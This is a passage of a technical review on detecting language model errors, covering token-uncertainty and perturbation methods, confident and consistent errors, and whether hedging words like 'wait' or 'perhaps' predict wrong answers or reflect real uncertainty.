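The perturbation figures are for the adversarial version, which usually did better than random noise. In all six mathematics and logic tests, *TokUR*'s weight noise ranked between entropy and adversarial perturbation at the 10% cut-off. The advantage over entropy was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, at eight points. With only 100 responses, that difference could be due to chance.

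Perturbation is clearly better than entropy at finding the first error, but more than half of first errors fall outside its top-ranked 10%. Ranking sentences by length would be a useful comparison, because a long sentence has more chances of containing one token with a high score. The test also leaves out sound solutions, where every flag would be a false alarm. Wen and colleagues note that their scores may not be comparable between responses, so a user would need another method to decide which responses to inspect.

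A false alarm may still be informative if it flags a correct step that the model sometimes gets wrong when the step is regenerated. Wen and colleagues also looked at responses in which every step was correct but the model often gave a different answer on repeated attempts. They regenerated each flagged sentence ten times from the same preceding text and had GPT-5.6 check the results. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest sentence in perturbation's top 10% went wrong in 31% of regenerations on average, compared with 23% for entropy.

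The method was less effective at detecting false claims in biographies of celebrities, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68 for the three smaller models. A sampling method, which checks whether claims recur in other generated responses, scored between 0.78 and 0.89. The sampling method was usually weak at detecting reasoning errors, partly because it also flagged the steps that followed from the first mistake.

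### Confident errors

A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HACK* with trivia and general-knowledge questions, whose short answers are easy to check. They had each model answer every question six times, once with its most likely tokens and five times with random sampling. If all six answers were right, they concluded that the model knew the answer. They then asked the question again with a different prompt.

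Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test. When instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". Across three models and several kinds of prompt, about 4% to 14% of known answers became wrong.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These percentages exclude errors made without that knowledge, so they don't measure how common confident errors are among all wrong answers.

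The confident errors were unlikely to be random noise, because they often recurred when the prompt changed. For Llama on the Natural Questions dataset, the confident errors under two kinds of prompt overlapped by 25.7% on average, compared with 5.1% for random sets of errors of the same size. Filters that withhold uncertain answers worked fairly well overall, but much less well on confident errors.

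Yeom and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to the right answer when it answered a factual question wrongly. They added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted version of the answer. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, this total was at least 0.2 for 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size.

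These figures probably overstate how often the model had the right answer available. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts toward the right answer, although some or all of it may belong to Levine. In about 80% of the cases, the first token matched the right answer and the rest did not. The remaining cases, between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers, are more convincing because the model gave the right answer substantial probability but started with a token that didn't fit it.

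In one such case, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and each could begin an accepted name. But the most likely token was "Mos", at 0.312, which began a wrong answer. It ranked first because the right answer's probability was split between different names. Entropy is fairly high here, but part of it comes from harmless variation in wording.

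Larger instruction-tuned models tended to assign the wrong token a higher probability. The average rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, it stayed at about 0.30 at every size. The trend suggests that instruction tuning makes some errors harder to detect from token probabilities, although 0.57 is still well short of certainty.

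Entropy was also a poor indicator of where these answers went wrong. In 500 full-sentence responses by Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed to its answer at the highest-entropy token only 20% of the time, and within one token of it 32% of the time. Entropy values at the commitment point overlapped substantially between right and wrong answers.

### Consistency and accuracy

One could try to solve the problem by training models to predict when they will be wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten small open models. The models had to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, without writing any reasoning. For each question, the researchers computed two quantities:

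accuracy = the probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy over the M answer options. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if one option is certain. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on new topics from 0.04, when the untrained models stated their confidence in words, to 0.73, when the researchers read it from the trained models' internal activations. But what the trained confidence measured depended on the questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different topics from a set of medical questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident on questions where it reliably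 chose the same wrong option.

On arithmetic questions, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Across all the datasets, confidence was closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on those that didn't. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question, and otherwise relied on how concentrated their answers were.

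*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four non-reasoning models and found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples from the same model. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of nine errors by one model and two of eight by another. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they show that a model's samples can all agree on a wrong answer.

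### What outside information adds

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 with 408, which is right, and 17 × 23 with 381, which is wrong (it should be 391), giving each answer a probability of 0.99 and spreading the remaining 0.01 in the same way. Entropy, token confidence and every other score computed only from these probabilities are then the same for both answers, so no threshold can flag the error without also flagging the correct answer.

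Repeated sampling and perturbation don't help if the wrong answer is as stable as the right one. Yax and colleagues write that a model "has no direct access to the truth, only to its own beliefs." False statements in the training data can produce the same internal signal as true ones.

This argument applies only when a model is as certain of an error as it is of correct answers. Even then, the same model might find the error if asked a different question. For example, a model that writes 381 for 17 × 23 might notice the mistake if it had to compute 17 × 20 + 17 × 3. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples, so asking directly gave information that repeated answers did not.

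Simhi and colleagues found that probes reading a model's internal activations detected confident errors almost as well as other errors, but the probes were trained on answers already marked right or wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four main types of error detector, and all of them did much worse on errors that a model repeated across samples.

Catching a consistent error requires a source of information that doesn't share it, such as a calculator for arithmetic or a proof checker for a formal proof. A known final answer can show that a solution failed, but not where. Ko and colleagues used known answers to locate cliff tokens, but this took 4,047 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors for 1,610 solutions, and the method can't locate an error if the model had no chance of success to begin with.

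*Too Consistent to Detect* proposes a probe that uses a separate verifier model and needs only one forward pass through it. The probe should work best when the two models make different mistakes, because a verifier that has learned the same false fact would probably accept it.

Labeled steps can also provide the missing information. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares models trained to judge each step of a solution. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many additional step labels, had the best overall result. A model trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step labels, had a very low F1.

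Token uncertainty can still help decide where to use an expensive check. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 review only the most uncertain sentences in unreliable solutions and send corrections back to the original model. On a set of precalculus problems, a majority vote among Llama's answers was right 43% of the time. When GPT-5.6 reviewed the top 10% of sentences, accuracy was 44% if entropy chose the sentences and 51% if adversarial perturbation did. With the top 20%, the figures were 51% and 54%, so the choice of signal mattered less.

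## Are hedged solutions more often wrong?

In most studies, wrong solutions contain more hedges than right ones, but the difference is usually small. A reader who relied on hedges to find errors would miss most of them. There is also little evidence that hedges help much in predicting whether a solution is wrong once its length is known.

### How to count hedges

Most researchers start with a word list, but the lists differ widely. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, count "perhaps", "maybe", "possibly", "it seems", "might" and "could" as hedges, and list "wait", "hmm", "however" and "alternatively" separately as thinking markers. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, use a much longer list of hedges that includes "would", "should", "often", "rather" and "essentially". Han-yu Wang (2026),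 in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counts the reflection words "wait", "actually" and "hmm" as hedges. Repeated use of "wait" would therefore raise a trace's hedging score in the last study but not in the other two.

Which solution counts as more hedged also depends on the unit. Suppose two solutions each have ten sentences and 100 words. One has three hedges, all in the same sentence, and the other has two hedges in different sentences. The first has more hedges per 100 words (3 against 2), but the second has more hedged sentences (20% against 10%). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) instead uses a net score, the number of confident words minus uncertain words per 100 words. A text with five uses of "clearly" and five of "perhaps" then gets the same score as a text with neither.

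Word lists also ignore context. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) matches only whole words, so "waiting" does not count as "wait", but this method would still count the "wait" in a word problem that asks how long Anna had to wait for a bus. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that "may" can give permission and "could" can describe an ability, so their count of such words is an upper limit on hedging. Such uses are common in mathematical writing. For example, "n may be any integer" expresses no uncertainty, and "if x were 3, the sum would be 10" states a definite consequence.

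Negation can make a hedge word express certainty, as in "This cannot possibly be prime". It can also express doubt without using any word from the lists of Wang and colleagues or Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, as in "I'm not sure". A hedge may also report someone else's doubt, as in "the student thinks the answer might be 12, but it is 14". It is unclear how often such errors occur. If they are equally common in right and wrong solutions, they only make a difference in hedging harder to detect, but if they are more common in one group, they can create a difference unrelated to doubt.

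A reader who understands the text can avoid some of these errors. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to find explanations for evidence, uses Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, to mark each phrase that presents something as possible or probable instead of as fact. Human raters can also judge hedging, although they don't always agree. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters sorted answers into hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" and plain statements) and assertive ("definitely"). Their agreement was only 0.498 at first, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they agreed on all of them.

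### Hedges in reasoning traces

In a study first posted in April 2025, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per question from reasoning models. They analysed the wording of solutions from two models, with 70 and 14 billion parameters, that were trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they divided the number of hedges and thinking markers by the length of the solution and compared the averages for right and wrong solutions. Both kinds of marker were more frequent in the wrong solutions, and question difficulty can't explain this because the solutions compared were to the same question. But the paper shows the size of the differences only in a graph, so it's hard to tell how well hedges would distinguish individual right solutions from wrong ones.

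Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from the markers whether a solution was right. Its F1 score was 0.747 for the larger model and 0.864 for the smaller. A classifier that called every solution right would score 0.75 if 60% of the solutions were right and 0.86 if 76% were. They do not report the percentage of solutions that were right alongside the scores, so the scores don't show how much the markers helped. The markers also include words such as "therefore" and "moreover", which aren't hedges.

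In August 2025, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of math problems up to olympiad level, and 2,088 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set from many disciplines. They correlated the share of sentences containing a hedge with accuracy. The last column of the table is a rough conversion of these correlations to AUROC, which assumes that the hedging rates of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width.

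| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Correlation with hedging | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | HLE | 8.6% | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HLE | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.54 |

The correlation for Claude on HLE was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The strongest correlation, −0.24, means hedging accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether DeepSeek-R1's answers were right. The correlations on HLE are weaker partly because few answers were right, which limits how strong a correlation can be. After the conversion, hedging looks about as informative for DeepSeek-R1 on HLE as for Claude on Omni-MATH.

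Problem difficulty could explain all four correlations, because each model answered each question only once. Models did hedge more on the harder benchmark, HLE, where the median share of hedged sentences was about 20%, compared with about 10% on Omni-MATH.

Some single words were more informative than the overall hedging rate. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's solutions containing "guess" were right about 30% of the time, 0.42 times its average rate. Claude's were right about 55% of the time, 0.80 times its average. For "stuck", the ratios were 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.78 for Claude. Unlike "would" or "rather", these words directly indicate that the model is having trouble, which may explain why a long list of hedges is less informative.

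But whether a word appears depends partly on the solution's length, because a longer solution has more chances to contain it. The 25 words most consistently linked to errors also include "positions", "constraints", "combination" and "four", which express no doubt. These words may instead indicate the topic, since they are common in discrete mathematics. Both models were weakest in that area of Omni-MATH, with accuracies of 58% and 55%, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra.

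Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested a simple filter that rejects any solution containing one of the five worst words. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on HLE, while the models' stated confidence scored only 0.065 and 0.085. But they seem to have chosen the words using all the solutions, including those they tested the filter on, which makes the filter look better than it would on new problems.

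### Hedges in explanations of classroom talk

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that correct reasoning contains more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", while faulty reasoning contains more hedges. They used transcripts of 63 school mathematics lessons. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled what the teacher was doing in each utterance, such as restating a pupil's words or pressing for reasoning, and briefly justified each label. The researchers marked each of the 30,300 labels right or wrong by comparing it with trained educators' labels.

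They then trained classifiers to predict from the words of the justification whether a label was correct. The best one, a random forest, combines the votes of 100 decision trees. On 6,110 labels held out from training, it had an F1 score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 81.1%.

The F1 score seems to measure how well the classifier recognised correct labels, because Ahtisham and colleagues credit its high recall (0.854) with keeping them from being discarded. If so, their figures imply that about 54% of the labels were correct and that the classifier caught about 76% of the wrong ones. Calling every label correct would give an F1 of 0.70, so the classifier is a substantial improvement on that baseline.

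It is much less clear that hedges are responsible. The classifier could use up to 3,227 words, and many of them reveal which label the model chose. "Verbatim" suggests restating, for example, and "classmate" suggests getting pupils to respond to each other. This matters if models are right more often with some labels than with others. Suppose two labels are equally common, and models are right 90% of the time with one and 30% of the time with the other. A classifier that only recognised the label would predict correctness with 80% accuracy without learning anything about the quality of the justification.

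Classifiers trained on one label at a time can't benefit from recognising the label. Their F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting pupils to relate to each other's ideas. F1 also tends to be lower for labels that are rarely right, so these figures don't prove that the main classifier relied on recognising labels, but they show that its overall score hides large differences between labels. The random split may also have helped the main classifier, because four models labelled the same lessons and justifications of the same utterance could be in both the training and test data.

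The evidence on hedging comes from a separate word count using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that sorts words into psychological categories. Tentative words such as "might" and "could" were more frequent in justifications of wrong labels than of correct ones (p < 0.001). According to the abstract, faulty reasoning was five times more likely to rely on hedging, but the results section shows the rates only in a graph.

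Causal words occurred 0.18 times per 100 words in justifications of right labels and 0.12 times in those of wrong ones (p = 0.015). If each justification had 20 words and at most one causal word, about one in 28 justifications of right labels would contain one, compared with one in 42 for wrong labels. Causal words would therefore be too rare to help a reader judge most labels.

Ahtisham and colleagues nevertheless interpret these results as evidence about mathematics. They write that valid derivations have explicit causal structures, and call low tentativeness "a reliable linguistic proxy for mathematical accuracy." Their data can't support this, because none of the texts contains a derivation. The lessons were about mathematics, but the models only had to classify what the teacher said. A single observation can justify a label, for example that the teacher repeated a pupil's "No" word for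 word.

The paper's own example also shows the quotation problem. To justify a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating." Here "might not" is part of a pupil's idea, and the model expresses no doubt about its label, but Ahtisham and colleagues present the phrase as a sign of the model's uncertainty. The sentence also contains "because", which should indicate a correct label. In another of their wrong-label examples, the teacher suggests that "dis" might mean "wrong", so "might" again comes from the classroom.

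Such examples could still produce a real association between hedges and errors. Tentative classroom talk may be harder to classify, and a model that describes it will repeat some of the speaker's hedges. The hedges would then help identify wrong labels, but only because they come from utterances that are hard to classify.

### Why a real difference gives a weak detector

*Wrong with Confidence* has clearer figures, because human raters coded the hedges. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93).

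To see why this gives a weak detector, suppose we pick one wrong and one right answer at random and use hedging to guess which is wrong. There are three possibilities that count toward AUROC:

- Only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the guess is correct. The probability is 0.247 × 0.889 = 0.220.
- Both have a hedge, which is a tie. The probability is 0.247 × 0.111 = 0.027.
- Neither has a hedge, which is also a tie. The probability is 0.753 × 0.889 = 0.669.

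Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.220 + (0.027 + 0.669)/2 = 0.568. The same calculation simplifies to

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2 = 0.568.

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.56 for hedging, using all three levels of the raters' scale. The figure is low because about 70% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are ties. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, hedging 24.7% of wrong answers would give an AUROC of only 0.62. An AUROC of 0.75 would require the hedging rate to be 50 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

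At these rates, 1,000 answers would include about 443 wrong ones. About 171 of the 1,000 would contain a hedge, and checking all of those would find 109 of the errors, compared with about 76 from checking 171 answers at random. That's a useful gain for no extra computation, but checking only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors.

Hedging was no better at identifying wrong answers when models had to guess what a question meant. For example, one question asked "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming the chief. When models answered such questions instead of asking for the missing detail, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. The share of wrong answers that were hedged rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be due to chance, while the share of right answers that were hedged doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. By the formula above, the AUROC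 would be 0.57 for complete questions and 0.55 for incomplete ones.

*Wrong with Confidence* tested short factual answers, so hedges might work differently in long solutions. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Some answers that count as unhedged contain weak hedges, because the raters' "qualified" level includes words such as "likely".

### Differences between models and tasks

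Hedges are a more useful sign of error in some models than in others. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Gemma 4 31B hedged 39.2% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 17.5%. Findings on reflection words conflict. Wang and colleagues found more of them in wrong solutions, but Gwak and colleagues found that they may be more frequent in correct traces by small reasoning models.

Training probably explains some of this variation. *It's All Training* (2026) tested small models trained on synthetic texts that explicitly mark claims as confident or uncertain. It compared traces with mostly confident markers to traces with mostly uncertain ones, using FActScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. In the three larger models, uncertain traces scored lower than confident ones, at 0.25 against 0.35 for the model with 350 million parameters, 0.40 against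 0.44 for the one with 600 million, and 0.41 against 0.50 for the third. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, both scored 0.17. A model can therefore learn to use hedges that carry some information, but the comparison is between topics, and models may simply be more uncertain about obscure ones.

Hedging can also be related to the quality of an argument when there is no correct answer. Henselmans and colleagues had nine models defend their judgements on 200 moral dilemmas against critical questions, and two of the nine also scored the defences. The defences with the weakest support for their claims contained 1.34 hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", per 100 words, compared with 0.88 in the others. The weakest and strongest defences had similar median lengths (738 and 767 words), so length doesn't explain the difference.

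The hedges may have caused the low scores instead of being a sign of some other flaw, because the judges gave lower scores when a model weakened its original claim under questioning. Part of the difference may also reflect the writing style of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, which accounted for 67.8% of all failed defences.

Other kinds of hedge gave different results in the same study. Phrases such as "I think" and "unclear" appeared in 27.1% of the weakly supported defences and 18.7% of the others, an AUROC of about 0.54. Words such as "sometimes" and "usually" were equally frequent in both groups. Contrast words such as "however" were slightly more frequent in defences with weak support for individual claims, but less frequent in those that failed to answer the critical questions as a whole. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that "however" can either qualify the model's own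 claim or introduce a reply to an objection. Combining all these words in one list would hide these differences.

The wording of a question can change how much a model hedges. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge everyday moral conflicts, then judge the same conflicts retold in the third person. The retelling made the models' explanations slightly more confident, by 0.082 words per 100 on the net score, or about one word in 1,200. Adding remarks meant to sway the verdict changed the score less. A hedging threshold chosen for one style of question may therefore not suit another.

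### Does hedging add anything to length?

A count of hedges may only reflect a solution's length, as it did for Qwen3-8B in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The hedging rate, which is the count divided by length, can also depend on length. Suppose a model spends the first 1,000 words of every solution on a derivation, with one hedge per 100 words. If it hasn't found an answer by then, it keeps searching, with three hedges per 100 words. A 1,000-word solution then has one hedge per 100 words, while a 3,000-word solution has 70 hedges, or 2.3 per 100. The longer solution has a higher hedging rate, but that rate can be calculated exactly from its length.

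This limits what we can conclude from the hedging rates of Wang and colleagues, because wrong solutions by their reasoning models also tended to be longer. The same applies to Mallappa's audit, which also counted reflection words. On MATH500, wrong solutions had 6.7 reflection words per 1,000 tokens and right ones had 5.8 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.0 to 1.8). On GSM8K, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9 (0.4 to 1.3). These differences are small even before any correction for length.

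Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found no relationship between length and accuracy on HLE, so length is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek-R1's hedging correlated with errors there. Difficulty could still explain the correlation, which was only −0.10. The researchers also trained classifiers on 25 chosen words. Adding the hedging rate did not significantly improve the predictions, and adding length made them worse. The words were therefore more useful than either measure, but the comparison doesn't isolate what hedging adds to length.

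Han-yu Wang analysed public data from six open-weight reasoning models. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedge markers per 1,000 characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). The analysis controlled for the model, the length of the trace and the puzzle, and therefore for difficulty. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models' attempts at the same puzzle.

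This is the strongest evidence that hedging helps predict errors even after accounting for length, but the markers were mainly reflection words. On Cortes, a set of problems about relationships between items, the analysis found no significant difference in hedging between correct and failed traces. Each model made only five to eight errors there, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. The failed traces did repeat more of their own phrases.

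Mallappa calculated a within-problem AUROC for token confidence with length removed. None of these studies reports the same measure for the rate of hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" in mathematical solutions. Until one does, there is little reason to expect hedge counts and length together to predict errors much better than length alone.

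## Do hedging words show what the model is unsure of?

Hedges can reflect real uncertainty even if they predict errors poorly, because a model can be unsure of an answer that turns out to be right. To test this, researchers compare hedges with the model's probabilities instead of with the correct answers. Words such as "wait" tend to appear where a model is unsure what to write next, but they are a less reliable sign that it is unsure of its answer. Models often keep hedging long after their answer has stopped changing.

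### Confidence around reflection words

Mallappa measured token confidence around reflection words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, expressing each value in standard deviations from the solution's own average to combine many occurrences. At the reflection word, confidence fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below average on MATH500 and 1.0 on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. If token confidence followed a bell curve, a token 1.3 standard deviations below average would have lower confidence than about 90% of the other tokens in the solution.

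Kim and colleagues similarly found that "wait" and "alternatively" had lower probability and higher entropy than other tokens in a set of reasoning traces, even in models that learned well from these traces. Reflection words are therefore not just random decoration in a model's text.

The drop in confidence in Mallappa's data had the same shape in correct and incorrect solutions, so it doesn't show whether a solution is wrong. It also doesn't show that the model is unsure of its answer. "Wait" usually starts a sentence, where many wordings are possible even when the mathematics is certain. The model might go on to recheck a sum, try another method or reread the question, and this choice alone would lower its confidence in the next token. Measuring confidence at other words that start sentences, such as "so" and "next", would show how much of the drop is specific to reflection.

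### When the answer settles

One way to measure a model's uncertainty about its answer is to interrupt its reasoning and make it answer early. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, testing gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They cut each reasoning trace after every sentence, closed the reasoning, and added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded the model's answer and the probability of the answer's first token.

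Suppose this probability is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.15, 0.20, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 after each of five sentences. The largest rise, 0.75, comes with the third sentence. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary:

i* = the sentence i with the largest value of p_i − p_(i−1),

where p_i is the probability after sentence i. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so answers tended to settle suddenly. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, and often only 13% to 23% of the way through gemma's. After it, the models often questioned or rechecked their work, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

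Hedges after the boundary therefore don't reflect much uncertainty about the answer. Hedges before it more often reflect real uncertainty. In many gpt-oss-20b traces, the model first favoured one or more other answers, with an average probability of 0.69, before switching to its final answer. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

The researchers also tested whether the text after the boundary affects the answer. Using gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025 problems, they changed a share of the numbers in the trace by up to 5 in either direction and had the model answer again. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

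| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

This comparison is uneven. When Scalena and colleagues changed numbers after the boundary, they left the original derivation in place, so the model could still read it. When they changed numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, so the model had no intact text to use. Changing the first part while keeping the rest would be a fairer test. The later text also has some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs.

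We should also expect hedges after the boundary to change nothing. If a "wait" leads the model to a different answer, the boundary will usually come after that "wait", so the hedges after the boundary are mostly ones that didn't change the answer. These results show that a reader can't treat every "wait" as evidence that the answer is still open, but they can't show that checking is useless, because a check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged.

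*Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a related distinction between a "wait" that comes before a jump in the answer's probability, as in "Wait, but actually", and one that comes after it, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". Counting hedging words does not separate the two.

Experiments on larger models also suggest that hedging can reflect real uncertainty without marking exactly where it occurs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They predicted each model's final answer from part of its trace by using a probe on its internal activations, forcing it to answer early, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini could tell what the answer would be. On the harder GPQA-Diamond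 questions, all three methods improved gradually, and at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1.

Boppana and colleagues found that a model backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe also detected large changes in the model's expected answer. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same point in the trace. Backtracking may therefore indicate that the model was unsure at some point in the response, but not necessarily at the sentence where it backtracked. Hard questions could also produce this association, because they may lead to both more backtracking and more changes of answer.

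### Phrases that go with a confident answer

Some tentative phrases even accompany higher confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After each model's reasoning, they added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability of the option it chose. They then used a regression to find which words and phrases, up to five words long, predicted this probability.

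For a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, phrases associated with higher confidence included "options hmm let", "option perhaps answer" and "answer alternatively perhaps". The phrases seem to leave out common words such as "me". Phrases associated with lower confidence included "denote" and "set equation let number", which are typical of setting up an equation. If these results hold generally, a reader who takes "perhaps" as a sign of doubt and equations as a sign of confidence would sometimes misjudge how certain the model is.

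The evidence on "perhaps" is mixed. Ozaki and colleagues list "maybe" and "perhaps" among the expressions that increase confidence, but in their regression "perhaps" alone has a clearly negative weight, −3.89. Only some longer phrases containing it have positive weights, and these are rare. One of these, "option perhaps answer", occurs 371 times, compared with 91,550 times for "perhaps". "Stuck" and "really stuck" also have negative weights, as one would expect if the words reflect real difficulty.

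A tentative phrase that accompanies a confident answer may still have been accurate when the model wrote it. The researchers measured confidence only at the end of the reasoning. A model might write "perhaps the answer is B", check the other options, and then become confident in B.

The result for equations may come from mixing different kinds of question. About 77% of the questions test reading comprehension or common sense, and 23% are mathematics or other technical questions. Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.95 on the first group and 0.80 on the second. A word such as "denote", which occurs almost only in mathematics, would then be associated with an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.92 overall, even if its presence were unrelated to confidence among mathematics problems.

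Ozaki and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may differ between tasks, but argue that their regression gave little weight to many task-specific phrases. But several of the phrases with the most negative weights, such as "km upstream km", "pythagorean theorem" and "selling price selling price", are clearly tied to particular problems. Mixing the datasets therefore probably explains at least part of the result. A separate regression on the mathematics questions would show whether setting up equations accompanies lower confidence there too.

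One of their experiments does separate the datasets. They identified confidence-raising phrases using the reading and common-sense questions, then told five models to avoid those phrases on the mathematics and technical questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all five. But the experiment tests only phrases that raise confidence, so it doesn't explain why equations are associated with lower confidence.

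The claim that the phrases themselves cause overconfidence also has a problem. When the researchers told the models to avoid the phrases, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in six of seven models and stayed the same in the other. When they told the models to use the phrases, the gap shrank in five of the seven. If the phrases were responsible, opposite instructions should not have similar effects. More likely, any extra instruction about wording changes how the models reason.

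### Does the same hedge always mean the same thing?

A model could use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader could learn to interpret the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They sampled several more responses to each question and had another model judge whether these contradicted each sentence of the original response. A sentence that 2 of 10 responses contradict has a confidence of 0.8. They averaged the confidence of all sentences containing "perhaps" to get the model's confidence level for that word.

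Within a dataset, a model's average confidence when it used a given hedge was fairly stable. It differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a reader would learn little from which hedge the model chose.

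At first sight, the models do seem to rank hedges consistently. The rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. However, Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions, and for most models the correlation fell when they removed it. These are some of the results:

| Model | Rank correlation, including unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
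| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
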